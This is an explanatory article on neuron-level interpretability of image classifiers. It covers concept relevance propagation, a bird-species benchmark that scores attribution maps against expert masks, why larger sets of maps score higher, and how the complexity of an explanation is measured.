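# Explanation quality and explanation complexity in neuron-level interpretability of vision models

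## What does it mean to explain a vision model neuron by neuron?

Neuron-level interpretability is a branch of explainable AI that accounts for a neural network's output through its individual internal units. For an image classifier, the output is a class label, such as a bird species, and the explanation usually consists of heatmaps laid over the photograph, one for each unit. The quality of an explanation can mean how closely the heatmaps pick out the features that distinguish the class, and its complexity is how much there is to read. The two tend to rise together. In *Less Is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce complexity while keeping most of the quality, using a bird species classifier as their test case.

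### Layers, channels and neurons

Their classifier is a convolutional neural network, the type of model most of these methods were built for. An image enters as a grid of pixel values and passes through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, small grids of learned weights that are often three by three. The network slides each filter across the layer's input and computes a weighted sum at every position. It then applies a nonlinear function, commonly one that sets negative values to zero. The result is a new grid of numbers, called a channel or feature map, with high values wherever the local pattern matches the filter. The next layer takes all the channels as input, so later filters respond to combinations of earlier patterns. The first layers detect edges and curves, later ones detect textures, and still later ones detect parts such as heads and wheels. A final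 layer turns the last channels into one score per class.

In this line of work, "neuron" normally means a whole channel. Strictly speaking, each position in a channel is its own neuron, and *Feature Visualization* (2017) treats single positions and whole channels as different things to study. But one filter, with one set of weights, produces every value in a channel, so a channel that responds to white stripes will do so wherever they appear in the photograph. For this reason, *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, by Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), ignores position and treats the channel as the unit. This leaves far fewer units to explain. Kondapaneni and colleagues used ResNet-34, a standard network with 34 layers, whose last convolutional layer produces 512 channels of 14 by 14 positions for their images, so that layer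 has 512 units to explain instead of 100,352.

Some evidence suggests that channels are sensible units. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) compared the activity of each unit in a network with visual concepts that people recognise. The network classified scenes, but many of its units matched kinds of object.

### Activation maps and attribution maps

Activation maps and attribution maps are heatmaps that look alike but show different things. An activation map shows where a channel responded. It comes from the forward pass, which computes class scores from pixels, and is the channel's grid of values enlarged to the size of the photograph. An attribution map shows how much each region contributed to a class score. It comes from a backward pass, which starts at that score and works back towards the pixels.

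A channel can respond strongly to something that had no bearing on the prediction. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) notes that when a horse has a rider, the most active channels may respond to the rider even if the horse is the object being explained. Achtibat and colleagues found a subtler case in four channels that all respond to buttons and keys. On a photograph of a remote control, the four activation maps look partly the same, but the attributions differ. The two channels for round buttons count in favour of "remote control", a channel for keyboard layouts counts against it, and the fourth has no effect. On a photograph of a laptop, the signs of the attributions are nearly reversed.

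### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The backward pass behind most neuron-level maps is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced. The method treats the class score as a quantity of "relevance" and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel holds a portion. The basic rule is

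R(i from j) = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, z_ij is the contribution of input i to neuron j in the forward pass (its activation times the connecting weight), and z_j is the sum of these contributions over all inputs to neuron j. The relevance of each input is the sum of the shares it receives from all the neurons it feeds, and the process then repeats one layer down.

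Suppose a neuron has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1. The first input supplied two thirds of the sum, so it gets two thirds of the relevance, which is 4, and the second gets 2. If the contributions had been 3 and −1, the inputs would get 9 and −3, where the negative relevance means that the second input is evidence against the class. In both cases the shares add up to 6. This property, called conservation, holds all the way back to the pixels, whose relevances sum to the class score.

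Conservation is only approximate in practice. The rule fails when z_j is zero and behaves badly near zero, so working versions add a small stabilising term. *Playing the network backward* (2026) points out that this term and the neuron's constant bias term each absorb some relevance. Several variants of the rule weight positive and negative contributions differently, and they give different heatmaps for the same prediction. LRP allows this variation because Bach and colleagues defined it as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm. Conservation rules out some bad maps, but they showed that a scheme can conserve relevance perfectly and still give every input the same sign as the prediction, which is seldom believable.

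Vision transformers, the other large family of image models, need extra rules because their attention weights and normalisation steps depend on the input and break conservation. *HiLRP* (2026) is one attempt to restore conservation across several transformer designs.

### One neuron at a time

An ordinary LRP map adds together the relevance that arrived through every neuron in the network. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), the method of Achtibat and colleagues, separates it again. At a chosen layer CRP sets the relevance of every neuron to zero except the chosen one, and then lets the backward pass carry on as before. In the formula this adds one factor, equal to 1 for the chosen neuron and 0 for all others:

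R(i from j) = (z_ij / z_j) × [1 if j is the chosen neuron, otherwise 0] × R_j

In a toy example, two neurons share a class score of 10, with relevance 6 for neuron A and 4 for neuron B. Both neurons draw on the same two regions of the image. The first region contributed 2 to neuron A and 1 to neuron B, and the second contributed 1 to neuron A and 3 to neuron B.

| Map | Region 1 | Region 2 | Total |
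|---|---|---|---|
| CRP, neuron A only | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| CRP, neuron B only | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| LRP, both neurons | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The LRP map is flat, so a reader would conclude that the two regions matter equally and for the same reason. The CRP maps, however, show two neurons with opposite preferences. Each CRP map sums to its neuron's relevance, so these sums can be used to rank neurons by importance for a given photograph.

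A CRP map shows where in an image a neuron's share of the evidence lies, but not what the neuron responds to there. A patch on a bird's head, for example, could matter for its colour, shape or texture. To show which, Achtibat and colleagues add reference images, which are other pictures from a dataset, cropped to the part that is relevant to the neuron. Earlier work used the pictures that activate the neuron most. Achtibat and colleagues instead use those in which the neuron is most relevant to a prediction, because a picture can activate a neuron without the network using that activation.

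In their example of a Northern Flicker, a spotted woodpecker, a single attribution map highlights the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. The CRP maps and reference images point to channels for red spots and for black eyes on the head, two channels for dots on the torso, and one for elongated dots and stripes on the wings. The dotted texture was the most relevant feature, which readers would have been unlikely to guess from the single map.

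The labels "red spot" and "dots" are the researchers' interpretation of the reference images. In an explanation, a concept is a unit meant for a person to understand, such as a wing stripe, and it may correspond to one neuron or a combination of several. CRP identifies relevant neurons, but someone still has to interpret them as concepts. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger et al., 2025) describes this manual naming as a bottleneck and uses a language model to do it instead. For a photograph of a lizard, the system names the five most relevant channels of a layer: lizards (41% of the relevance), elongated shapes with distinct edges (21%), green leaves or stems (21%), scaly texture (9%) and circular holes (8%), which here refers to the eye. These shares add up to 100%, so they must describe how relevance is divided among these five channels, and they do not show how much of the prediction passed through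 the rest of the layer.

CRP is still used. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026), for instance, applies it to models that outline or locate objects in images.

### One heatmap for everything

The more familiar kind of explanation gives a single map per class. The best-known example is *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which weights each channel's activation map in the last convolutional layer by the average rate at which the class score changes with that channel's values. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. Related methods such as LayerCAM and XGradCAM compute the weights differently. The resulting map takes little compute and is good at separating one class from another, so in a picture of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map covers the cat. The map is also coarse, with 14 by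 14 cells in the original paper's main networks.

Once the channels are added together, the heatmap no longer shows how much each one contributed to a given cell. Higher resolution would not help, because LRP without the CRP filter produces finely detailed maps with the same defect. Achtibat and colleagues remark that single attribution maps for birds almost always point to the head or upper body, whatever the species. Such maps reveal little about how the network tells one sparrow species from another.

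They also tested whether the separation helps people. They trained one network to rely on a thick black border around its images and another to ignore it. Non-experts, 25 for each explanation method, then judged from the explanations whether the border had influenced a prediction. With CRP maps and reference images, participants recognised the influence in 89% of the cases where it existed and ruled it out in 73% of those where it did not. With Grad-CAM the figures were 75% and 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Yet participants rated CRP the least clear of the five methods tested. Achtibat and colleagues suspect that the amount of information overwhelmed some of them.

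### Where thousands of maps come from

CRP can make a map for every neuron in every convolutional layer, so one photograph can have as many maps as the network has channels. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) gives the number of channels in ResNet-34 in its architecture table.

| Stage | Convolutional layers | Channels per layer | Channels in the stage |
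|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 6 | 64 | 384 |
| 3 | 8 | 128 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 12 | 256 | 3,072 |
| 5 | 6 | 512 | 3,072 |
| All | 33 | | 7,616 |

Common versions of the network have three extra small convolutions on the shortcut connections between stages, which bring the total to 8,512 maps. Kondapaneni and colleagues count about 8,000 per image. ResNet-34 is one of the smaller ResNets, and the count grows with every added layer and channel. Many of these maps will be close to empty for a given photograph. Ranking neurons by relevance moves those maps to the bottom of the list, but it doesn't determine where a reader should stop.

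### Neurons with several meanings

A second difficulty is that some neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe the standard example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether some subtle shared feature might explain the mixture, they generated images that excite the neuron. The images showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things.

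A neuron can also have one meaning but several uses. Achtibat and colleagues describe a channel that responds to thin white strokes and helps the model recognize watermarks, a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. One description covers all three uses, whereas any short name for the cat and car neuron will be wrong some of the time.

Olah and colleagues suspect that the cause is superposition, in which a network spreads one feature over many neurons to store more features than it has neurons. In InceptionV1, they found a clean car detector in one layer, and the next layer spread its signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Cars and dogs rarely occupy the same spot in a picture, so sharing neurons between them interferes little with the network's performance, but it makes those neurons harder to interpret.

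Polysemanticity seems to be worst in the layers whose concepts would be most useful in an explanation. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) scored every channel in two successive stages of a network for polysemanticity. The median score in the later stage was higher than three quarters of the scores in the earlier one. The later stage is also the one with channels for object parts that a bird guide would name, such as wings. *QPM* (2025), a study of a classifier built to use few features per class, offers a more hopeful hypothesis for bird classifiers. It proposes that a neuron may have one meaning in the neighbourhood of a particular species and a mixture of meanings across the whole dataset. If so, reference images drawn from a single class could give a neuron a name that is accurate for that class but misleading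 elsewhere.

Because of such findings, much of the field has moved away from single neurons. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers increasingly look for features in combinations of neurons. For example, they use sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to represent a layer's activity as a few active features.

Whichever unit is chosen, showing fewer maps saves reading time but loses detail. One heatmap is quick to read, but it blends the wing stripe, the eye and the branch behind the bird into a single patch of colour. Separate maps keep them apart, but reading all 7,616 maps of ResNet-34 for one photograph would take more than ten hours at five seconds each. Kondapaneni and colleagues chose a compromise of ten maps per image and judged the maps by how well they matched features that bird experts use.

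## Why do more attribution maps match expert annotations better?

Kondapaneni and colleagues scored each set of maps by how closely its best maps matched features from a bird guide. Larger sets have an advantage partly because only the best-fitting map counts for each feature, so extra maps can raise the score but cannot lower it. Larger sets can also capture more of what the network has learned, because a network uses different neurons for different features and often spreads one feature over several neurons. The results on birds do not show how much each cause contributes.

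### The bird benchmark

The photographs come from CUB-200-2011, a widely used collection covering 200 bird species. It has labels for parts, such as the beak, and for attributes, such as the beak's shape, but these are too general to tell similar species apart. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore made their own annotations for five species that people often confuse: the Bohemian and Cedar Waxwings, and the Song, White-crowned and White-throated Sparrows. They took two to four diagnostic features per species, such as the Bohemian Waxwing's white wing stripes and the Cedar Waxwing's yellow belly, from AllAboutBirds, the online guide of the Cornell Lab of Ornithology.

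They then paid one annotator a flat fee of $125 to outline every visible feature by hand in 60 photographs of each species. Each outline is called an expert feature mask because the features come from the guide. The annotator only had to find them in the picture and was told not to guess where hidden parts might be. The researchers reviewed all 300 photographs, asked for corrections, and approved the masks before running any explanation methods, so they could not have adjusted the masks to favour one method.

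Only one person drew the masks, so we can't estimate how much two annotators would disagree. This matters most for thin features. If a second annotator drew a six-pixel-wide stripe two pixels to one side, the two outlines would share four pixels of width and together cover eight, so their overlap would be only 4/8, or one half.

The researchers studied a ResNet-34 that they trained on all 200 species. It correctly identifies 81.8% of test photographs. Its accuracy on the five species ranges from 77.3% for the Song Sparrow to 100% for the Cedar Waxwing and the White-crowned Sparrow. Kondapaneni and colleagues have since added ten more species to the dataset.

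### The best-match score

The score rests on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Identical regions have an IoU of 1 and regions that don't touch have an IoU of 0. An attribution map has a value at every pixel, so it first needs a threshold that turns it into a region. For a photograph x and a feature f, the best-match score at threshold t is

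Q_f(x, t) = max over all maps a of IoU(a > t, V_f)

Here "a > t" is the part of map a with values above the threshold t, and V_f is the expert mask for the feature. The maximum runs over every map the method produced for that photograph. The method's score for the feature is the average of these maximums over the photographs of a species.

Map values run from 0 to 255, and Kondapaneni and colleagues tried seven thresholds between 0 and 250. For each method and species, they kept the threshold with the highest mean IoU on a held-out part of the data. The chosen thresholds differ a good deal between methods. They were 100 to 200 for Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are broad and coarse, but only 25 to 100 for the maps from 300 CRP neurons. Picking the best threshold also inflates the score a little, but this effect should be much smaller than that of picking the best of hundreds of maps, because there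 are only seven thresholds and they were compared on separate photographs.

### Why extra maps cannot hurt

The best-match score is the highest IoU between any of a method's maps and the expert annotation, so at a fixed threshold, adding maps can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose a method produces three maps whose IoU with a wing stripe is 0.10, 0.35 and 0.20. Its score is 0.35. If the method adds 297 maps that all lie on the sky, the score stays at 0.35. If one of the added maps instead reaches 0.40, the score rises to 0.40. Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that more maps would probably improve a method's score, which is why they report the number of maps separately and count a higher number against the method.

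The best-match score behaves like recall without precision. Recall is the share of the true items that a method finds, and precision is the share of its output that is correct. If a method produces 300 maps and three of them match a bird's three features, it has perfect recall but a precision of 1%.

IoU on its own penalises excess. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) calculates how several measures respond to labelling errors when a neuron matches its concept perfectly. Removing half of the concept's labels lowers recall by 0.5 without changing precision, while adding an equal number of wrong labels lowers precision by 0.5 without changing recall. IoU falls by 0.5 in both cases. A single map that covers half the bird will therefore score badly against a wing stripe. But taking the maximum over several maps removes this penalty when the excess consists of whole maps.

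One reason to ignore precision here is that the masks are incomplete. When Kondapaneni and colleagues grouped similar maps across photographs of the White-throated Sparrow, one group highlighted two white wingbars. AllAboutBirds describes these wingbars, but the researchers had not included them as a feature to annotate. Those maps would have counted as errors under a strict precision measure.

A milder remedy is to let each map count for only one feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares this one-to-one matching with best-match scoring for features from language models. The average similarity was only slightly lower with one-to-one matching, and the difference came from features whose best match was already paired with another feature. On the bird benchmark, this rule would stop one broad map from counting as a match for both a beak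 and a crown. It would do little to offset the advantage of having more maps, since a method with 300 maps and three features to match could still use its best three and leave the other 297 unmatched.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

A made-up example shows how much the number of maps could matter. Suppose each map has a 1% chance of matching a given feature well by luck, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n maps matches is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

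| Independent maps | Chance of at least one good match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 20 | 18.2% |
| 300 | 95.1% |

Going from 10 maps to 300 makes an unlikely match almost certain, even though no single map is better. But this assumes that the maps are independent, and real maps are not. Many neurons respond to the same part of the bird, and a second map of the head does not improve the chance of matching the wing. If 300 maps amount to only 20 distinct ones, the chance of a match is 18.2%, not 95.1%. The number of distinct maps therefore matters more than the total number, and nobody has measured it for the bird classifier.

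The best IoU also grows more slowly as the number of maps increases. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) gives an approximation for the largest of n independent, normally distributed values. By that formula, the best of 10 lies about 1.3 standard deviations above the average, the best of 300 about 2.7, and the best of 8,000 about 3.7. IoU values are not normally distributed, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the first few hundred maps bring most of the gain from chance.

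### What the comparison of methods found

Kondapaneni and colleagues compared two sets of CRP maps. CRP-300 has one map for each of the 300 neurons most relevant, on average, across a species' photographs, and CRP-10 has maps for only the top ten. They also tested Grad-CAM and three related methods, LayerCAM, XGradCAM and FullGrad. These normally give a single heatmap, so the researchers took one from every convolutional layer, which produced a few dozen candidate maps per method.

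CRP-300 had the highest mean IoU over all species and features. The researchers' own method, which condenses the 300 maps into ten, came second. CRP-10 did much worse on every feature, even though it has as many maps as the condensed set, and this seems to be because its maps repeat each other. In the examples the researchers show, the maps of the top ten neurons look alike and cover much of the bird. Ranking neurons by relevance favours those that respond to whatever matters most for the species, so the top ten can easily all respond to variations of one feature.

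CRP-300's higher score than CRP-10 is weaker evidence than it looks. The 300 neurons include the ten, so CRP-300 could not score lower at an equal threshold. Both sets used the same threshold for the Song Sparrow and the White-crowned Sparrow, so the ranking for those species followed from the definition of the score. Only the size of the gap is informative, and it combines the gain from better neurons with the gain from more attempts.

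This guarantee doesn't apply when two methods produce different maps, and CRP-300 did lose some of those comparisons. Grad-CAM or one of its relatives scored higher on three features:

- the whitish moustache stripe of the Song Sparrow
- the white throat patch of the White-throated Sparrow
- the white undertail of the Cedar Waxwing

Scores for these features tended to be low, and every method scored low on the undertail. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that the network may not detect such features, or may always encode them together with something else. The condensed set also beat CRP-300 on the Cedar Waxwing's yellow belly and the White-crowned Sparrow's brown head stripes. Having more maps is thus an advantage, but a few dozen or even ten maps of another kind can score higher than a larger set.

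### Features that involve several neurons

Networks often spread one feature over several neurons, which is another reason, besides luck, to expect a better match from 300 neurons than from ten. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) made the most thorough early measurement of this in *Net2Vec*. They used Broden, a collection of more than 60,000 images labelled for objects, parts, materials, colours and other concepts. For 682 of these concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels.

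For each concept, they first found the single filter in a layer whose strongest responses best outlined it. They then trained a weighted combination of all the layer's filters to outline the same concept, and compared the two by IoU on images not used for selection or training. Their main network was AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single filter. "Detecting" means deciding whether the concept is anywhere in the image.

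| Layer | Outlining the concept | Detecting the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Even for colours, which one might expect a single filter to handle, combinations of filters did up to four times as well as single filters. Most concepts needed only some of a layer's filters. In the last layer, performance at outlining concepts peaked at about 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. With more than 8 filters, performance on parts and materials fell because training became less stable.

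Fong and Vedaldi also found that filters often serve several concepts. One filter in the last layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, around 15% of the filters were each the best single match for at least 20 concepts. *Identifying interpretable subspaces in image representations*, a more recent study of other networks, similarly reports that individual features explain less than 20% of the representation space in leading models, and that groups of features are easier to interpret.

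These findings may not fully apply to the birds. In *Net2Vec*, the combinations failed mostly for concepts with few training examples and for very small objects, which covered less than 1% of the image on average. A moustache stripe may well be that small. More importantly, the best-match score never combines maps. If the network divides a wing stripe between five neurons, a set with all five maps is scored only on the best one. Extra neurons then help only if one of them covers the feature more completely than the rest, or if the method merges their maps before scoring.

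One experiment by Kondapaneni and colleagues does point to a real effect. They condensed between 10 and 300 neurons into ten maps each time, and the mean IoU rose with the number of neurons for every species. Because the number of maps was fixed, the improvement cannot come from having more maps to compare. Chance may still explain part of it, because ten maps condensed from 300 neurons are probably more varied than ten condensed from ten similar neurons, and a more varied set is more likely to include a match by chance.

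### A control with random maps

Scoring an equal number of maps that are unrelated to the features would separate luck from real matches. For the bird benchmark, one could score the 300 CRP maps of one photograph against the masks of another photograph of the same species. These maps would have realistic sizes and shapes, and would tend to lie near the middle of the picture, where the bird usually is. Repeating this with 10, 50, 100 and 300 maps would show how fast the score rises by luck alone. The network's contribution would be the difference between these scores and those of the same number of maps scored against their own photograph's masks.

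Kondapaneni and colleagues report no such baseline, but they have put about 24 gigabytes of the study's data in a public archive, including a large file of explanations. Another group may be able to use these data to run the comparison.

The closest existing control is in *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which introduced Broden. The study counted the different concepts that matched at least one unit in a layer, where a match meant an IoU above 0.04 over the whole dataset. This count can also rise simply because a layer has more units. To test whether the matches were accidental, the study randomly mixed the 256 channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer into 256 new ones. The mixing is a rotation that later layers can undo, so the new channels contain the same information and support the same predictions. The count fell by 80%, whereas it would have stayed about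 the same if the matches had depended only on the number of channels.

Bau and colleagues also varied the number of units directly. Widening the layer from 256 to 768 units produced many more matched concepts, but widening it further to 1,024 and 2,048 units added no significant number. If each new unit had been another independent draw, the count should have kept growing. The plateau suggests that the network had no more separate concepts to learn, or at least none with labels in Broden.

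The result of the rotation test depends on the architecture. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models* repeated the test on newer networks. Random mixing again reduced the number of matches in ResNet-50, a larger relative of the bird classifier, but it made no difference when the researchers removed the step that sets negative values to zero at the end of each block. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks this step, mixing increased the number of matches. The bird classifier, a ResNet-34, has the step, so its individual neurons probably do have a special status. In networks without the step, a match between a neuron and a concept is much weaker evidence about that neuron.

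*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the matches in *Network Dissection* as weak. Even the best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.3, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. The random mixing shows that most of these weak matches are not accidents, but it does not show that they are good.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) also uses random maps as a baseline, although for a different measure. Its consistency score reflects whether a concept highlights similar things in different images, with similarity measured by a separate vision model. Random maps scored 0.0005 when the images came from all 1,000 classes of a large dataset, but 0.40 when they all came from one class. Pictures of the same kind of object resemble each other so much that even random regions look consistent. *FaCT* therefore subtracts the random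 baseline from every score. The bird benchmark also works within one species at a time, so its random baseline could be well above zero too.

None of these experiments scored random maps against hand-drawn masks with a best-match rule, so how much of CRP-300's advantage comes from luck is unknown. The 1% example cannot be used to estimate it, because the true chance of a match depends on the size of the feature. A map that covers a whole bird has an IoU of 0.30 with a belly that makes up 30% of the bird, but only 0.02 with a stripe that makes up 2%.

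Another safeguard would be to choose the neuron in advance, since the best-match score can come from a different neuron in each photograph. Fong and Vedaldi selected the best filter for a concept on one set of images and scored that same filter on another. This helps because a neuron that matches by chance in one photograph seldom does so in another. With the 1% chance from the example above, at least one of 300 independent maps matches a feature in a given photograph 95% of the time, but the chance that at least one neuron matches it in both of two given photographs is only about 3%.

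### Split and merged features

An accurate map can get a low score because the network and the bird guide divide the bird into different parts. The expert mask for the Bohemian Waxwing's white wing stripes covers two stripes, but Kondapaneni and colleagues found that their condensed maps often showed each stripe separately. If the stripes are equal in size and a map covers exactly one of them, the shared area is one stripe, the combined area is two, and the IoU is 0.5. A second map that covers the other stripe also gets 0.5, so the score for the pair is still 0.5 even though together they cover the whole feature.

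The opposite happened with the White-crowned Sparrow, where one group of maps showed the orange beak and the black-striped crown together, although the guide lists them as two features. The table shows how this affects the score if the crown is three times the size of the beak.

| Map covers | Expert mask | Shared area | Combined area | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wing stripe | Both wing stripes | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
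| Beak and crown | Beak | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Beak and crown | Crown | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

Merging lowers the smaller feature's score much more than the larger one's. This may partly explain why small markings such as the moustache stripe scored poorly, since they lie close to other markings on the head.

Large sets of maps also have an advantage because the same markings can be grouped in different ways. Among 300 neurons, some may respond to one stripe, some to both and some to the whole wing. The score is then based on whichever grouping matches the guide's. A set of ten maps usually covers only one grouping, so it scores lower if the guide uses another.

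More maps do not help if the method divides the same evidence more finely. When Kondapaneni and colleagues condensed the 300 maps into different numbers of components, from 3 to 250, the fit with the masks improved up to about 25 components for most species and then declined. The rule that extra maps cannot hurt applies only when they are added to an existing set. Here the method computes all the components afresh each time, so the set of 250 does not contain the set of 25. The smaller components probably split features that the guide treats as wholes.

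The problem extends beyond birds. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared their model's concepts with human labels for object parts and found several that the labels could not capture. Some had no label, such as the mast of a ship or the grass around an animal. Others were finer than the labels, such as the windows of a minivan or the blaze on a dog's face. An IoU measure would score all of these as poor concepts.

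### Agreement with experts and faithfulness

A high best-match score shows that some maps coincide with features experts care about, but not that the network relies on those features. Faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects what the model computes, is a separate property. A program that ignored the classifier and outlined every part of every bird would score very well on the benchmark, but its maps would reveal nothing about how the classifier works.

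CRP maps come from the network's own calculations, but *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* points out that a match between a unit and a labelled region does not show what role the unit plays in the prediction. Determining that role requires an intervention, such as removing the unit and checking whether the network can still use the concept.

A low score is just as hard to interpret. The white undertail of the Cedar Waxwing scored poorly with every method, yet the network identified all the Cedar Waxwings in its test set. The simplest explanation is that it recognises the species by other features, such as the yellow belly. If so, an attribution map that leaves out the undertail is correct but still gets a low score.

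The network may also use features that no guide would list as part of the bird. One group of maps for the Cedar Waxwing highlighted thin branches. Kondapaneni and colleagues note that the guide describes the species perching at the tips of such branches to reach fruit, so the branches are a sensible clue. But a map of a branch has an IoU of 0 with every mask on the bird. If the classifier does rely on branches, a user would want to know, because it might fail on a waxwing in a different setting.

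Kondapaneni and colleagues use the benchmark both to test whether the network has learned the same features as human experts and to compare methods of explaining that network. These purposes can conflict, because a low score can be a genuine finding about the model in the first case but counts against the explanation in the second. Comparing methods on the same network helps, because it holds the learned features constant, but the benchmark still favours whichever method produces maps that look most like the parts in a bird guide.

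## How is the complexity of an explanation measured?

Most measures of complexity count something, such as heatmaps, concepts or connections in the model. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines complexity as the mental effort users need to understand an explanation, but the formulas it surveys measure various notions of size. Size is easier to compute than effort and requires no human participants.

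The choice of measure can change the result even for a very short explanation. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "Cedar Waxwing", and five concepts account for the whole score, with shares of 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. Depending on the measure, this explanation has 5, 4, 3 or about 3.8 concepts.

### The number of maps

Kondapaneni and colleagues define complexity as the total number of attribution maps that a method produces:

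complexity = |E|

E is the set of all maps for all photographs. The comparison between methods, however, uses the number of maps per photograph. The table shows both versions for the 300 annotated photographs.

| Maps | Per photograph | For 300 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of ResNet-34 | about 8,000 | about 2.4 million |
| CRP-300 | 300 | 90,000 |
| Condensed set | 10 | 3,000 |

The ratios are the same in both columns, so the switch does not affect the finding that the condensed set is one thirtieth the size of CRP-300.

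CRP-10 and the condensed method both produce 10 maps per photograph and 600 per species, but these counts don't measure how much a reader has to learn. CRP-10 uses the same ten neurons for every photograph of a species, so a reader could learn ten meanings and apply them to all 60 photographs. The condensed method computes ten new maps for each photograph, and the third map of one photograph may not show the same feature as the third map of the next. Unless a further step matches the maps across photographs, the reader has to interpret all 600 separately.

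In the waxwing example, the count is 5 if every concept gets a map, even though the first concept matters ten times as much as the last. A single heatmap that blends all five would have a complexity of 1, the lowest possible. But Kondapaneni and colleagues themselves argue that such maps tend to be too complex, because people process complicated information better in separate pieces. The number of maps is therefore a fair way to compare methods only if their maps are about equally easy to read.

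### The coverage count

A coverage count leaves out concepts that contribute little. It ranks the concepts by the size of their contributions and counts how many it takes to reach a set share of the total. If R₁ is the largest contribution, R₂ the next largest and so on, the coverage count at level τ is

the smallest n for which |R₁| + … + |Rₙ| ≥ τ × (|R₁| + … + |R_N|)

where N is the number of concepts. In the waxwing example, the first two concepts cover 70% and the first three cover 85%, so the count is 3 at the 80% level. At the 95% level it is 4.

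Dreyer and colleagues applied this measure at the 80% level to models that outline or locate objects. They treated each channel as a concept, used its total relevance as its contribution, and divided the count by the number of channels in the layer. A result of 20% would mean about 102 channels in a layer of 512. Their description is slightly ambiguous because it counts the channels for which the running total is "smaller than 80 %". If this excludes the channel that reaches the threshold, the count in the waxwing example is 2 instead of 3. That difference is negligible in a layer with hundreds of channels but not in an explanation with five concepts.

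The formula uses absolute values, so evidence against a class counts as much as evidence for it. This is reasonable, since a reader may need to know about both, but it means that 80% coverage is not the same as 80% of the class score. If the last two waxwing concepts contributed −10 and −5, the coverage count would still be 3, but those three concepts would add up to 85, more than the net score of 70.

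### The Number of Effective Concepts

The next two measures come from work on concept bottleneck models (CBMs), classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as "yellow belly", and then predict the class from them. To score a class, the model multiplies each concept's value by its weight for that class and adds up the products. A concept with a weight of zero has no influence on that class's score.

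The Number of Effective Concepts (NEC), which Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, introduced, is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = (1/C) × Σᵢ Σⱼ [1 if Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0, otherwise 0]

Here C is the number of classes and Wᵢⱼ is the weight of concept j for class i. If only the five waxwing concepts have non-zero weights for that species, the species adds 5 to the sum.

Researchers can set the NEC in advance. Srivastava and colleagues train the final layer with a penalty strong enough to make most of its weights zero. They then relax the penalty in steps, choose the version whose NEC is closest to the target, and remove its smallest weights until the NEC matches the target exactly. They recommend a target of 5 so that users can easily inspect every concept behind a decision.

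A low NEC is also meant to limit information leakage, which occurs when concept values carry information about the class that is unrelated to the concepts' names. Srivastava and colleagues prove that even random concepts can leak information. Suppose a network represents an image by d numbers, and each of k "concepts" is a random mixture of those numbers. A final layer that uses these mixtures can approximate any linear classifier built on the original numbers, with an expected squared error at most proportional to 1 − k/d. This bound is zero when k equals d, because d random mixtures of d numbers almost certainly preserve all the information in them. For example, if the network uses 512 numbers, 512 meaningless concepts are enough to match the original classifier. High accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model's concepts are meaningful. Restricting each class to a few weights makes it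 much harder for the final layer to undo the mixing.

One could instead train a model without a limit and show users only its top five concepts. Srivastava and colleagues tested a version of this on bird photographs by keeping only the five largest weights for each class and checking how many predictions changed. For three earlier models without a limit, LF-CBM, LaBo and LM4CV, 49%, 81% and 98% of predictions changed respectively, which shows that five concepts can be a poor account of a model that uses many more. For their own model, which they had trained to an NEC of 5, only 0.12% changed, but this was almost guaranteed because there were hardly any other weights to remove. The test is also not quite the same as showing users a short list, because it selects the largest weights for a class, whereas such lists usually show the largest contributions for a particular image.

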